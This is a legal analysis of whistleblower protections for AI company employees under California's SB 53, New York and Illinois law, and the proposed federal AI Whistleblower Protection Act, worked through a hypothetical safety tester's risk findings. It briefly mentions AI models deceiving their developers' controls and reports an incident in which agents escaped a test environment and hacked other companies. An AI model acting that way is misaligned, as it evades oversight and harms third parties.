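SB 53 added sections 1107 and 1107.1 for companies that train the most advanced AI models. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, and only OpenAI as a large one. Anthropic had already published a framework for complying with the act.

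### Who may report, and to whom

Only a "covered employee" may report a danger under section 1107.1. FindLaw publishes the definition, which is an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or unauthorised access or changes to them, resulting in death, injury or property damage
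- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

The Institute for Law & AI thinks that most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but that a court might read the definition much more broadly or narrowly. A broad reading could include everyone who works on information security, since they help prevent theft of the weights, while a narrow one might include only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks. The tester is probably covered under either reading, because testing whether a model can help with biological weapons is a way of assessing catastrophic risk. A contractor doing the same tests is probably not covered, although one who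 worked full-time for a single company might persuade a court to treat them as an employee.

This list of incidents determines which employees are covered. It does not limit what they may report, which includes dangers that have not yet harmed anyone. The list has caused some confusion about this. The San Francisco Public Press, for example, concluded after an investigation that, except for predicted catastrophes and violations of law, employees have protection only after somebody has been hurt.

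A covered employee may report a concern to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The tester does not have to report to the company first. Luskin (2025) complains in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the act does not settle whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, or whether "Attorney General" means California's or the country's. The act lets covered employees use a hotline run by California's Attorney General, so the term presumably includes the state official.

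The list does not include the press, outside evaluators, or the state's Office of Emergency Services, although companies must report critical safety incidents to that office.

Section 1107.1 also bars developers from using contracts to prevent these disclosures, and unlike section 1102.5, it has no exception for trade secrets. A confidentiality agreement should therefore not stop the tester from giving test results to the Attorney General. Federal trade secret law could still be a problem, because its immunity covers only reports of suspected violations of law.

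### How the act turns some risk questions into violations

Covered employees may report that the developer has violated the act, or that a catastrophic risk from its work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. In both cases they need reasonable cause to believe it. Other employees can report violations of the act under section 1102.5 but have no equivalent right to report such a danger.

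Some violations of the act are closely tied to judgments about risk. The act requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). If the developer skips a test its framework requires, an employee can therefore report a violation of state law, and the company could face a penalty of up to $1 million.

The company still writes the framework, which the act requires to describe how the company defines dangerous capabilities and how it reviews safeguards before a release. The act sets no level of risk above which a release is forbidden. A company may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

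The act also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, or about how they manage it. Suppose the tester's employer publishes a report claiming the new model creates no material risk of a biological attack. If the executives privately accepted the estimate of 1 in 200, the tester could report the claim as a violation. If they had consulted biologists and sincerely preferred an estimate of 1 in 20,000, the company could rely on the act's exception for good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. A court would then have to consider whether the lower estimate was reasonable, which is very close to the question the tester wanted somebody to examine.

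A company that openly accepted a 1 in 200 risk would have misled nobody, so this duty would not stop the release. It could still have some effect, because few companies would want to publish that they accept such a risk.

### Findings A and B under the statute

The tester's employer has followed its framework and made no misleading statements, so the tester has to rely on the right to report a danger. A danger counts as a "catastrophic risk" only if it meets several requirements at once.

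| Requirement | Finding A: biological attack | Finding B: bombing |
|---|---|---|
| A listed kind of harm | Met, if the model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon | Not met |
| More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Met, with 200 deaths | Not met by 20 deaths |
| A single incident | Met, with one attack | Met, with one bombing |
| A foreseeable and material risk | Arguable at 1 in 200 | Easier to argue at 1 in 20 |
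| Expected deaths | 1/200 × 200 = 1 | 1/20 × 20 = 1 |

Finding B does not qualify, whatever the number of casualties, because the act does not list that kind of harm. The act lists expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but not with conventional explosives. It also lists cyberattacks and certain crimes, such as murder, that a model commits with no meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. These do not apply to finding B because a person plants the bomb after getting advice from the model.

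The casualty threshold is a second, less certain obstacle. Serious injuries count as well as deaths, so a bombing that killed 20 people and seriously injured 31 would meet the threshold, with 51 casualties. But it would still not be the kind of harm the law covers, so the tester could not report it as a catastrophic risk even if its probability rose from 1 in 20 to 1 in 2, giving ten expected deaths.

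The threshold can also exclude biological attacks. If a model created a 1 in 10 chance of an attack that killed exactly 50 people and seriously injured nobody else, the expected deaths would be five, but the act requires more than 50 casualties. The Institute for Law & AI similarly objects to the single-incident requirement because a model might endanger hundreds of lives in separate events, none large enough to qualify.

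For finding A, the hardest requirement to meet is probably that the risk be "foreseeable and material". The tester has foreseen the attack from test results, but the act does not define "material". The company could argue that 199 out of 200 such releases would lead to no attack. The tester could reply that few people would board an aeroplane with a 1 in 200 chance of crashing, and that a developer making 20 such releases would face about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one attack (1 − 0.995^20 ≈ 0.095). If a court required the harm to be more likely than not, the act would protect very few warnings of disaster.

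Finding A could still fall under the act even if, as the manager argues, a competitor's model already offers the same help. The act disregards information from a model only if substantially similar information is publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model), such as a published textbook. A competitor's chatbot would not qualify. However, the manager could argue that a release that gives attackers nothing new does not "materially contribute" to any deaths.

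The danger must also be specific and substantial. Finding A concerns a particular model and a particular way of causing harm, so it seems specific enough. Whether the danger is substantial depends on much the same arguments as whether the risk is material.

Finding A may therefore qualify, but finding B cannot. The reasons for treating them differently support giving priority to finding A more than they support letting a company fire someone for reporting finding B. Police and explosives laws already deal with bombings, and a bomb's effects are usually confined to one place, whereas a contagious disease could spread much further than the tester predicted. Legislators may also have wanted to keep the number of reports small.

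### The internal process

A large developer must provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can anonymously report a violation of the act or a danger from a catastrophic risk. According to section 1107.1 at FindLaw, the company must give the person who made the report a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

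These duties go further than the commitments OpenAI has published about its safety process or Anthropic about its general forum. The company must tell the tester what it is doing about finding A, and the directors must eventually see the report even if a compliance officer thinks it is mistaken. But the act does not require the company to delay the release, so the first monthly update and the quarterly report could both arrive afterward.

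The Institute for Law & AI points out that the act does not explain what makes a process reasonable. A company could apparently put its own lawyers or an executive who might be the subject of a report in charge of the process. The act also does not explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify who made an anonymous report. If only covered employees can use the channel, the company will have fewer people to suspect.

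The test for using the channel is also looser than the test for legal protection. An employee may use the channel if they believe "in good faith" that there is a danger, which requires honesty. To win a retaliation case, the employee must have had "reasonable cause to believe" it, which also requires facts that could support the belief. Suppose a junior tester reads one ambiguous chat transcript and sincerely concludes that the model could cause an epidemic. The tester may use the channel, but if the company identifies and fires them, a court might find that the transcript did not give them reasonable cause.

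It makes sense for a company to hear weak evidence as well as strong, because a poorly supported report may reach someone who has the missing facts. But an employee deciding whether to report cannot be sure that a court would find them protected. The legislature could have removed this risk by protecting every good-faith report made through the internal channel and keeping the stricter test for reports to the government.

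### Retaliation and remedies

If the company fires the tester for reporting finding A, the tester can sue. The tester must show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the tester anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. This considerably helps employees, who seldom have written proof of why an employer fired them.

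A court can also grant a temporary injunction while the case continues. It must consider whether refusing one would discourage other employees from using their rights. An appeal by the company does not suspend the order.

The financial penalty is much smaller. The Institute for Law & AI calculates it at no more than $10,000 per violation, compared with a maximum of $1 million for breaches such as failing to publish a required document. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in $10,000 about every 11 minutes. The penalty may not apply to the tester's case at all, because section 1102.5 imposes it for violations of "this section" and the tester's protection comes from section 1107.1. If it does apply, the employee receives the money.

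A private lawsuit is therefore a greater deterrent than the penalty, but lawyers disagree about what an employee could win. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises in *California expands whistleblower retaliation protections for employees in the AI sector* (2025) that covered employees may seek injunctions, legal fees and damages for any harm they suffer. Luskin objects that the act does not specify compensatory damages, punitive damages or back pay, and expects litigation over what is available. The San Francisco Public Press adds that the act does not mention lost equity, which could cost an AI researcher far more than lost salary. Luskin also notes that the act permits arbitration agreements, so a company might be able to keep the dispute out of open court.

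### What the Attorney General can do with a warning

SB 53's protection from retaliation does not give anyone the power to stop a model's release. The Institute for Law & AI warns that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when no law has been broken. The Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

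An official who received finding A could pass it on. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains that the Attorney General must refer calls to the hotline to the appropriate government authority, and that officials must keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review. SB 53 also exempts employees' reports from public records requests and lets the Attorney General send them to the legislature, the governor, federal officials or state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. But the act does not require any of these officials to decide whether 1 in 200 is plausible, or to ask the company to wait.

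Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI had urged California to plan for this. Their *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) suggested that a secure hotline or office, with procedures for handling and acting on disclosures, might matter even more than protection from retaliation. California had a hotline but would also need people who understood test results. In September 2025, when the bill still made the Attorney General responsible for incident reports, the state's Department of Justice estimated that it would need eight new staff, at about $2 million a year. The legislature then gave that responsibility to the Office of Emergency Services.

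The California Attorney General's Office has since tried another route, announcing in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) on November 15, 2026 that it was suing OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents. The office accuses the company of misleading the public and of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. In the lawsuit, the office calls OpenAI a "public nuisance", according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

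California law already forbids public nuisances, which include some activities that endanger a whole community. If the court agrees that unsafe AI development can be a public nuisance, the Attorney General would have a stronger basis for acting on a warning like the tester's. An employee might also be able to report a dangerous release as a suspected violation of law. The lawsuit was less than three weeks old in early December. It concerns incidents that had already happened, so it may be of little help to someone warning about future harm.

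### How the bill changed

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's broader AI safety bill, SB 1047. The March draft (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) differed considerably from the law Newsom signed on September 29.

| | Draft of March 27, 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties | More than 100 | More than 50, in a single incident |
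| Who may report a danger | Employees, corporate officers, and contractors and unpaid advisers who work on the risk | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Cyberattacks | Any that cause enough harm | Only those a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight |
| What may not block a report | A rule, regulation or policy | A rule, regulation, policy or contract |

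Some of the changes favoured employees over the companies. Halving the casualty threshold let employees report smaller disasters, and adding the word "contract" addressed the Institute for Law & AI's concern that the draft might not cover individual nondisclosure agreements.

Most of the narrowing came late. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the September 2 version, already gives the threshold as 50 deaths but still includes contractors. Three days later, amendments removed contractors and cut the maximum penalty for breaches of the act from $10 million to $1 million. When the San Francisco Public Press asked Senator Wiener to explain the late changes, he could not recall the details, and a spokesperson declined to name the people involved.

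A working group that Newsom appointed after the veto had written in its draft report about actions that pose a risk and "violate company policies" without breaking any law. Bullock and Arnold worried that legislators might conclude that a warning should be protected only if the company had broken its own policy. Such a rule would discourage companies from adopting strong policies, because each new commitment would give employees something else to report. It would also exclude the tester, whose employer has followed its policy.

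Under SB 53, an employee can report a catastrophic risk even if the company has not breached its own policy. Employees can also report violations of the act, but this gives large developers a similar incentive to write vague frameworks. A developer can violate the act by skipping a specific test it promised, but it is much harder to catch in a violation if it promised only "appropriate testing." Readers may notice if the frameworks become vaguer, but an employee cannot report a violation merely because a framework is weak.

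### Colorado's and Illinois's bills

In 2025 Colorado legislators considered a simpler rule in HB25-1212, which did not become law. According to Bullock and Arnold, the bill would have protected an AI developer's employee who had reasonable cause to believe that the developer was putting the public at substantial risk, "even if the developer is not out of compliance with any law". The test did not require a minimum number of casualties or list specific weapons.

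| | Finding A | Finding B |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1102.5 | Not protected | Not protected |
| SB 53 | Possibly protected | Not protected |
| Colorado's HB25-1212 | Probably protected | Probably protected |

Under the Colorado bill, the tester could have reported both findings and argued about whether each risk was substantial. That would have made expected harm much more relevant, although a court might still have given extra weight to the larger disaster. The disadvantage is that the bill set no numerical threshold, so reasonable people could disagree about whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of a single death was substantial.

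An Illinois bill from the same year, HB 3506, used the idea of "critical risks", much as early drafts of SB 53 did. The bill would have mattered less to employees because a general Illinois law already protected good-faith reports of substantial and specific dangers.

### Objections from both sides

Business groups opposed the protection for risk judgments as too vague. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Legislature's analysis of the September 5 version of the bill, quotes a joint letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations. They argued that whistleblower law deliberately concerns illegal acts so that everyone knows what they may report. They wrote that researchers try new things and often disagree about what is risky, and that the phrase "specific and substantial danger" is inherently subjective.

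The objection has some merit, because two honest testers could disagree about finding A. But a court applying the reasonable-cause test would not have to decide which tester was right. The groups also weakened their own case when they argued that existing protections were adequate, because they cited federal law that, by their account, protects reports of "substantial and specific dangers."

Other critics thought the act protected too little. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group that had supported an early draft, told the San Francisco Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause enough damage. She exaggerates the legal test, which requires reasonable cause, not proof. But the law may still look that way to a nervous employee, who has to estimate the number of victims before knowing whether it is safe to speak.

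Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower coverage as a compromise. AI companies feared that if too many people had protection, some would misuse it to expose trade secrets or embarrass their employers. Anthropic supported the bill and, in its letter to legislators, listed clear protection for reports of substantial dangers as one of the bill's merits. The act protects reports only to officials and people inside the company, so extending it to contractors would not have given them a right to publish anything, which weakens Gandhi's argument.

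Wiener called the protection for warnings about safety practices that break no law "a very bold new step" and said it was the first he knew of. Other laws had protected such warnings for years, but SB 53 gave employees of California's AI companies new protection. Before it, no California statute clearly protected the tester in reporting finding A to the Attorney General.

### Use, proposed amendments and federal preemption

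There are no official figures yet on how many employees have used the act. From January 1, 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual report with anonymised information about the employee reports the office has reviewed. This annual report would be more useful if it separated warnings about dangers from reports of violations and recorded what officials did about each, but the act does not require this.

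The best-known allegation of a breach in 2026 came from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported in September that the group had accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including some on loss of control. An OpenAI employee who suspected the same thing would have been protected in reporting it, because a large developer must follow its published framework. An employee who had read the assessments and thought the risks too high would have been protected only if the concern met the test for catastrophic risk.

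SB 53 is also limited in which incidents it covers. In July, OpenAI disclosed a security breach in which its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not apply to the incident. The likely reason is that a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and a cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk only if it could seriously hurt more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. To be protected, an employee who had warned beforehand that the test environment was insecure would have needed reasonable cause to believe that an escape could do that much harm.

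Wiener said in November 2025 that there were no plans to update the act, but by September 2026 he was calling the gap a mistake. OpenAI had originally opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but it also wanted changes and asked the state to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Better safeguards would not necessarily let more people report dangers, because that would require legislators to change the definitions of "covered employee" and "catastrophic risk". The act requires a yearly review, starting by January 2027, but only of the definitions that determine which models and companies it covers.

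In December 2025 President Trump ordered the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI regulations. Congress could also override the act, which does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill from two House members that would suspend some state laws for three years. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the bill would stop states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". The Senate draft that Stan reported in September would override state AI laws too, but both drafts were still proposals.

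Section 1107.1 might survive the House draft if a court considered it an employment law, but a company could argue that it isn't one because it applies only to AI developers. Section 1102.5 is much more likely to survive, since it applies to every industry. It also covers violations of federal law, so if Congress replaced California's duties with its own, employees who reported breaches would still be protected. The tester would be worse off if only section 1102.5 survived, because it does not protect warnings about dangers that break no law.

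## Federal bills and the "substantial and specific danger" standard

California's SB 53 does not protect an employee who reports finding B, the bombing risk. Some other American laws use an older test with no list of weapons or minimum number of victims. They protect an employee who warns of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if no one has broken a rule. Federal employees have had this protection for decades, and New York and Illinois give it to private employees. A bill in Congress would extend a version of it nationwide to people who work on AI.

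### How the standard works for federal employees

Congress wrote the phrase "substantial and specific danger" into federal employment law in 1978 and strengthened the protection with the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers most civilian employees of federal agencies. Employees must reasonably believe that what they disclose is evidence of such a danger, but they do not have to show that the danger is real.

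The leading case is Chambers v. Department of the Interior. In December 2003 Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, told the Washington Post that her force was short of officers. She said accidents had increased on a parkway near Washington, where two officers were often on patrol instead of the recommended four. The department dismissed her in July 2004. It could lawfully decide how many officers to fund, so it could present her as a manager who disliked her budget.

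The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, at first applied a test designed for complaints of gross mismanagement. Under that test, a policy decision has to be so bad that reasonable people could not debate it. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled that this was the wrong test for a warning about public safety. The ruling matters for risk judgments because reasonable people can nearly always debate a decision to accept a risk.

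In 2010 the same court set out three factors for deciding whether a danger is substantial and specific: how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen, and how bad it would be. A harm that could occur only under speculative or improbable conditions does not qualify. In 1999 the court had rejected such a warning from a prison psychologist worried about the arrangements for suicidal inmates. But it sided with Chambers, whose warning concerned a particular road, a particular shortage and accidents that were already happening. The Board ordered her reinstatement in January 2011, six and a half years after her dismissal.

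Congress amended the law in 2012 so that a communication about a lawful, discretionary policy decision is protected only if the employee reasonably believes it is evidence of a listed problem, such as a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger. A police chief who says the department should spend less on offices and more on patrols is therefore unprotected. A chief who says the same lawful budget leaves two officers on a road where crashes are rising may be protected.

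Federal employees can also take such a warning to the press, unless the information is classified or a law specifically prohibits its release. In 2003, Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter that the Transportation Security Administration was cancelling overnight missions to save money, shortly after it had warned marshals about a possible hijacking plot. The agency reversed the decision after a public outcry and later dismissed MacLean. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency's own secrecy regulations did not count as a law prohibiting the disclosure. MacLean also thought the cancellations were illegal, so his disclosure was not based purely on a judgment about risk, but it shows that a warning can change a decision officials have already made.

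### New York and Illinois

Until 2022, section 740 of New York's Labor Law mainly protected employees who reported a violation of law that created a substantial and specific danger to the public. Since January 2022, a reasonable belief in either a violation or such a danger has been enough, so a tester employed in New York could report finding A, the 1 in 200 chance of a biological attack, without alleging that the company had broken any rule.

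The New York law covers reports to a supervisor or a public body. Employees must normally make a good-faith effort to notify the employer before going to a public body. Exceptions include cases of imminent and serious danger and cases in which the supervisor already knows of the problem and will not correct it. If the executives had read the tester's estimate and refused to act on it, the tester could probably go straight to a public body.

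The Illinois statute, as the Institute for Law & AI quotes it, requires only a "good faith belief" that the employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". New York also requires the belief to be reasonable, so the junior tester with one ambiguous chat transcript might be protected in Illinois but not in New York.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, observe that most state laws protect only reports of legal violations. They name New York as an exception, and Illinois is another. But most of the leading American developers are based in California, and an employee's protection usually depends on where they work. If two colleagues ran the same test on the same model, one in San Francisco and one in New York, only the New York employee could safely report finding B to the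 government.

### Findings A and B under the standard

A court that borrowed the factors from Chambers would have to consider the following.

| | Finding A: biological attack | Finding B: bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20 |
| Timing | Any time after release | Any time after release |
| Consequences | 200 deaths | 20 deaths |
| Expected deaths | 1/200 × 200 = 1 | 1/20 × 20 = 1 |

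Both findings are much more specific than a general fear of AI because they concern a particular model, a particular way of causing harm and an imminent release. Twenty deaths are plainly a substantial danger, so Finding B has a good chance of protection under this standard, though it has none under SB 53.

The result for finding A is harder to predict. The factors include both the likelihood and the severity of harm, but the court in Chambers did not say how to combine them. The harm in finding A is ten times less likely than the harm in finding B but would kill ten times as many people, so a judge who weighed the two factors together would see the same expected number of deaths in each. Another judge might require a minimum likelihood before considering the number of deaths. If that minimum were 1 in 100, finding B would qualify and finding A would not, which is the reverse of the likely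 result in California. No court has set such a minimum, but a judge could naturally describe a 1 in 200 chance as "improbable".

How the tester explains the estimate could also affect the result. Suppose there is a 1 in 2 chance that a serious group tries to use the model, a 1 in 5 chance that it then gets past the safeguards and obtains useful help, and a 1 in 20 chance that it then carries out the attack. The overall chance is 1/2 × 1/5 × 1/20 = 1/200. A judge who hears that three uncertain events must all happen may think the danger is speculative, although the estimate already allows for each of them. The tester would do better to begin with the overall figure and the evidence behind it.

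According to Sayidali and colleagues, courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. They argue that the standard suits the uncertain risks of AI better than California's threshold does. This is true for finding B and many smaller dangers, but whether it is true for very unlikely disasters depends on how courts treat small probabilities.

### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act covers

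The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S. 1792, would bring this standard to the AI industry. Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, introduced it on May 15, 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, introduced the companion bill in the House, according to LawAI's favourable assessment. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups endorsed the bill in a letter that described insiders' disclosures as "often about conduct that was dangerous but not yet illegal".

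The U.S. Senate bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors at any company that pays them for work, regardless of the company's revenue or whether it has trained a large model. It also protects people whose jobs do not involve safety. A contractor who ran the tests would be covered, and so would an engineer in another department who read the results.

The bill protects reports of an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". An AI violation is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. An AI security vulnerability is a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology.

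Under this bill, an employee could report a security vulnerability without alleging a breach of law, a substantial danger or a failure to respond. Had it been in force, an employee at Anthropic could have reported that the company's models were vulnerable to theft by sophisticated insiders, even after Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude that threat. The bill would make it easier to report that a model could be stolen than that it could help someone kill people.

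The category would not cover every security failure, however. Before the Hugging Face breach, which Sayidali and colleagues discuss, an OpenAI employee who warned that the test environment was insecure would have been predicting that the model would get out, rather than that a thief would break in. The employee would have had to rely on the clause about dangers and argue that a break-in at other companies threatened public safety or national security.

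Protected reports can go to the Attorney General, a regulator or law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, the employee's supervisor, or anyone at the company with authority to deal with the problem. The employee does not have to try the company first. The bill does not protect disclosures to the press. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would also protect public disclosure if official channels have failed, if using them would be futile, or if the employee reasonably believes the danger is imminent and serious. They acknowledge that American law has no precedent for letting private-sector employees go directly to the public.

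### When the company has considered the danger and accepted it

Under the law for federal employees and the New York and Illinois statutes, an employee can report a danger alone. S. 1792 adds the words "failure to appropriately respond", so the employee has to report both a danger and a poor response to it. How well the clause fits finding A therefore depends on what the company has done by the time the tester reports it.

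| When the tester reports finding A | Has the company failed to respond? |
|---|---|
| To a manager, on the day the tests end | Probably not, as nobody has had time to respond |
| To a federal agency, after a month with no reply | Probably yes |
| After the company adds safeguards that cut the risk to 1 in 2,000 | Hard to argue |
| After executives read the estimate, accept 1 in 200 and approve the release | Depends on what "appropriately" means |

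The first row shows a gap in protection for the tester's first report to a manager, which is the report most likely to change the release because there is still time to act on it. If the company fired the tester the same afternoon, it could argue that the report did not concern a failure of any kind. The tester could reply that the report was about the plan to release the model on schedule, and that doing so would be a failure to respond. A court might accept this, but protection for a first warning about a danger should not depend on such a strained argument.

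In the last row, the company knows about the danger and accepts it. The bill does not define an "appropriate" response. If "appropriate" describes the process, the tester will probably lose, because the company can show that qualified people read the estimate, discussed it and recorded their reasons. If it describes the result, the tester can argue that no response that leaves a 1 in 200 chance of 200 deaths is appropriate. OpenAI's internal safety review raises a similar problem, because it checks mainly whether the right people had enough information.

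Gitau and colleagues call the language unprecedented in federal whistleblower law and expect courts to take years to settle it. They object that the employee must establish both that the danger exists and that the response to it was inadequate, and that an employer could cite any response, however cosmetic, in its defence. Their proposed amendment would delete that language and protect reports of the danger itself.

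Their description of the burden is slightly too pessimistic. The bill protects information about conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" is an AI violation, so the tester would need a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate, not proof. A tester with strong test results and a one-page memo dismissing them would probably meet that standard. In a clear case, the bill probably protects a warning about an accepted danger, but the tester's lawyer could not promise that protection in advance. The amendment would remove most of the doubt and would also protect the first report to a manager.

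### Remedies and the ban on waivers

An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary had not made a final decision within 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The bill takes its procedures and burdens of proof from the aviation whistleblower law. The employee would have to show that the report contributed to the employer's action, and the employer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

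An employee who wins would get their job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. The bill gives up to six years to bring the court case, but the employee must first file a complaint with the Secretary, and the aviation law allows only 90 days to do that. Someone who spent four months looking for a lawyer might be too late to file the complaint and therefore unable to go to court.

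Double back pay may also be worth less than it sounds, because the bill does not mention equity. Gitau and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers have median pay of about $557,000 a year, of which 44% to 57% is equity. For an engineer who gets half of that in equity and is out of work for a year, double back pay comes to about $1.1 million if the court counts the equity and about $557,000 if it does not. Courts have disagreed about how to value shares that an employee has not yet earned, and the employee cannot know in advance which figure applies.

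Gitau and colleagues also want the law to presume retaliation when an employer acts against a worker within 90 days of a report, and to protect workers whose visas depend on their employer. A foreign researcher who loses a job may have to leave the country long before a court rules.

No contract could waive the rights in the bill, and employers could not require employees to go through arbitration before seeking relief. Confidentiality agreements like those OpenAI's staff objected to in 2024 would therefore not remove the protection for a report, but a company could still ask people to sign them. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which found that broad agreements discourage reporting even when courts would not enforce them, because employees do not know they are unenforceable.

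Under Rule 21F-17, the Securities and Exchange Commission can already punish a company for imposing an agreement that impedes reports to the Commission, even if the agreement silences nobody. The Commission brought a record number of these cases in the 2024 financial year, including one with an $18 million penalty. Gitau and colleagues would add a similar rule to the AI bill. This would most help employees who are still deciding whether to report, and they probably outnumber those who end up in court.

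### Would it protect every policy disagreement?

Business groups in California objected that similar wording in SB 53 was inherently subjective, and S. 1792 has no minimum number of deaths to ease that concern. It also lacks the exclusion for lawful policy decisions that Congress included in the law for federal employees. An employer might fear that any researcher who lost an argument about a launch could become difficult to dismiss by claiming to have reported a danger.

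Some complaints from earlier in 2026 suggest where courts would draw the line. Zoë Hitzig resigned over the plan for advertisements in ChatGPT. The plan may have been unwise, but an employee would struggle to describe it as a specific danger to public health or safety. Geoffrey Irving warned of human extinction, the largest possible harm, but he did not tie his warning to a particular model, decision or date, so a court could reasonably treat it as a view about the whole industry. The tester's findings are more specific because they cover what the model can do, who might misuse it and when the danger begins.

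Some cases would still be difficult to decide under the three factors. David Robinson's essay mixed general criticism of OpenAI's culture with details of one slow shutdown. An employee who sent the same material to a regulator might be protected for the details but not for the general criticism.

The "failure to appropriately respond" clause may be an attempt to exclude mere disagreement, since it concerns what the employer did about a danger. The 2012 amendment for federal employees does this more neatly by excluding complaints about lawful policy decisions unless they provide evidence of danger, so employees do not have to evaluate their employer's response. Congress could use that language in the AI bill in place of the disputed words.

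Protecting some mistaken warnings would also place only a limited burden on companies. S. 1792 would not stop a release or oblige anyone to agree with the tester. The company could still dismiss an employee for poor work if it had clear evidence that it would have done so without the report. It could not fire someone for telling an official that a product might kill people if that belief was reasonable but mistaken. It would also spend some money defending against weak claims, but the cost would be small for a company of this size.

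### Trade secrets

The other main objection is that employees would give away valuable information. A report about finding A might include the tester's prompts, the model's answers and details of unreleased safeguards. The bill reduces this risk by protecting only reports to officials and to people inside the company, so it would not protect an employee who gave the same information to a competitor or a newspaper.

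The objection is stronger for some official recipients. The bill lets an employee send the file to any of the 535 voting members of Congress. The Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in debate, and the bill contains no rules on how their offices should store the information. The bill also refers to "the appropriate regulatory official" without naming one. The Institute for Law & AI recommends a designated federal office or hotline with experience in handling sensitive information, and suggests that Congress could limit protection to reports made there if developers are worried about secrets. Some transport safety laws already direct an agency to set up a reporting process. With a designated office, the tester would also know whom to call.

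The tester may also be liable for revealing trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act grants immunity only for reports of suspected violations of law, so it may not cover a report that describes a risk but alleges no violation, even if the tester sends it to the right official.

S. 1792 does not clearly fix this. The bill counts a failure to respond to a danger as an "AI violation", so the tester could argue that reporting such a failure means reporting a suspected violation of law. But while the bill forbids companies to retaliate against people who report a danger, it does not forbid them to respond badly to the danger itself. A company that accepts a 1 in 200 risk would therefore have committed an "AI violation" without having broken any law.

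The gap could even remove the employee's protection from retaliation, because the bill protects only a "lawful act". A company could argue that handing over trade secrets without immunity is unlawful, so the report is not protected. The ban on waivers would not settle this, because it only stops the company from relying on a contract, and trade secret rights also come from statute. The tester could answer that Congress would hardly protect reports to regulators and leave people open to a lawsuit for making them. This is a sensible argument, but few people would want to be the first to test it in court against a company that can afford many more lawyers.

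Congress could fix the problem with a sentence extending the immunity to confidential reports of a substantial and specific danger. Until then, the tester could lower the risk by giving an official the conclusion and a general account of the evidence, without the prompts or technical details. The official might then struggle to judge whether 1 in 200 was plausible, and might have no power to demand the missing details from the company.

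### The defence amendment and the House drafts

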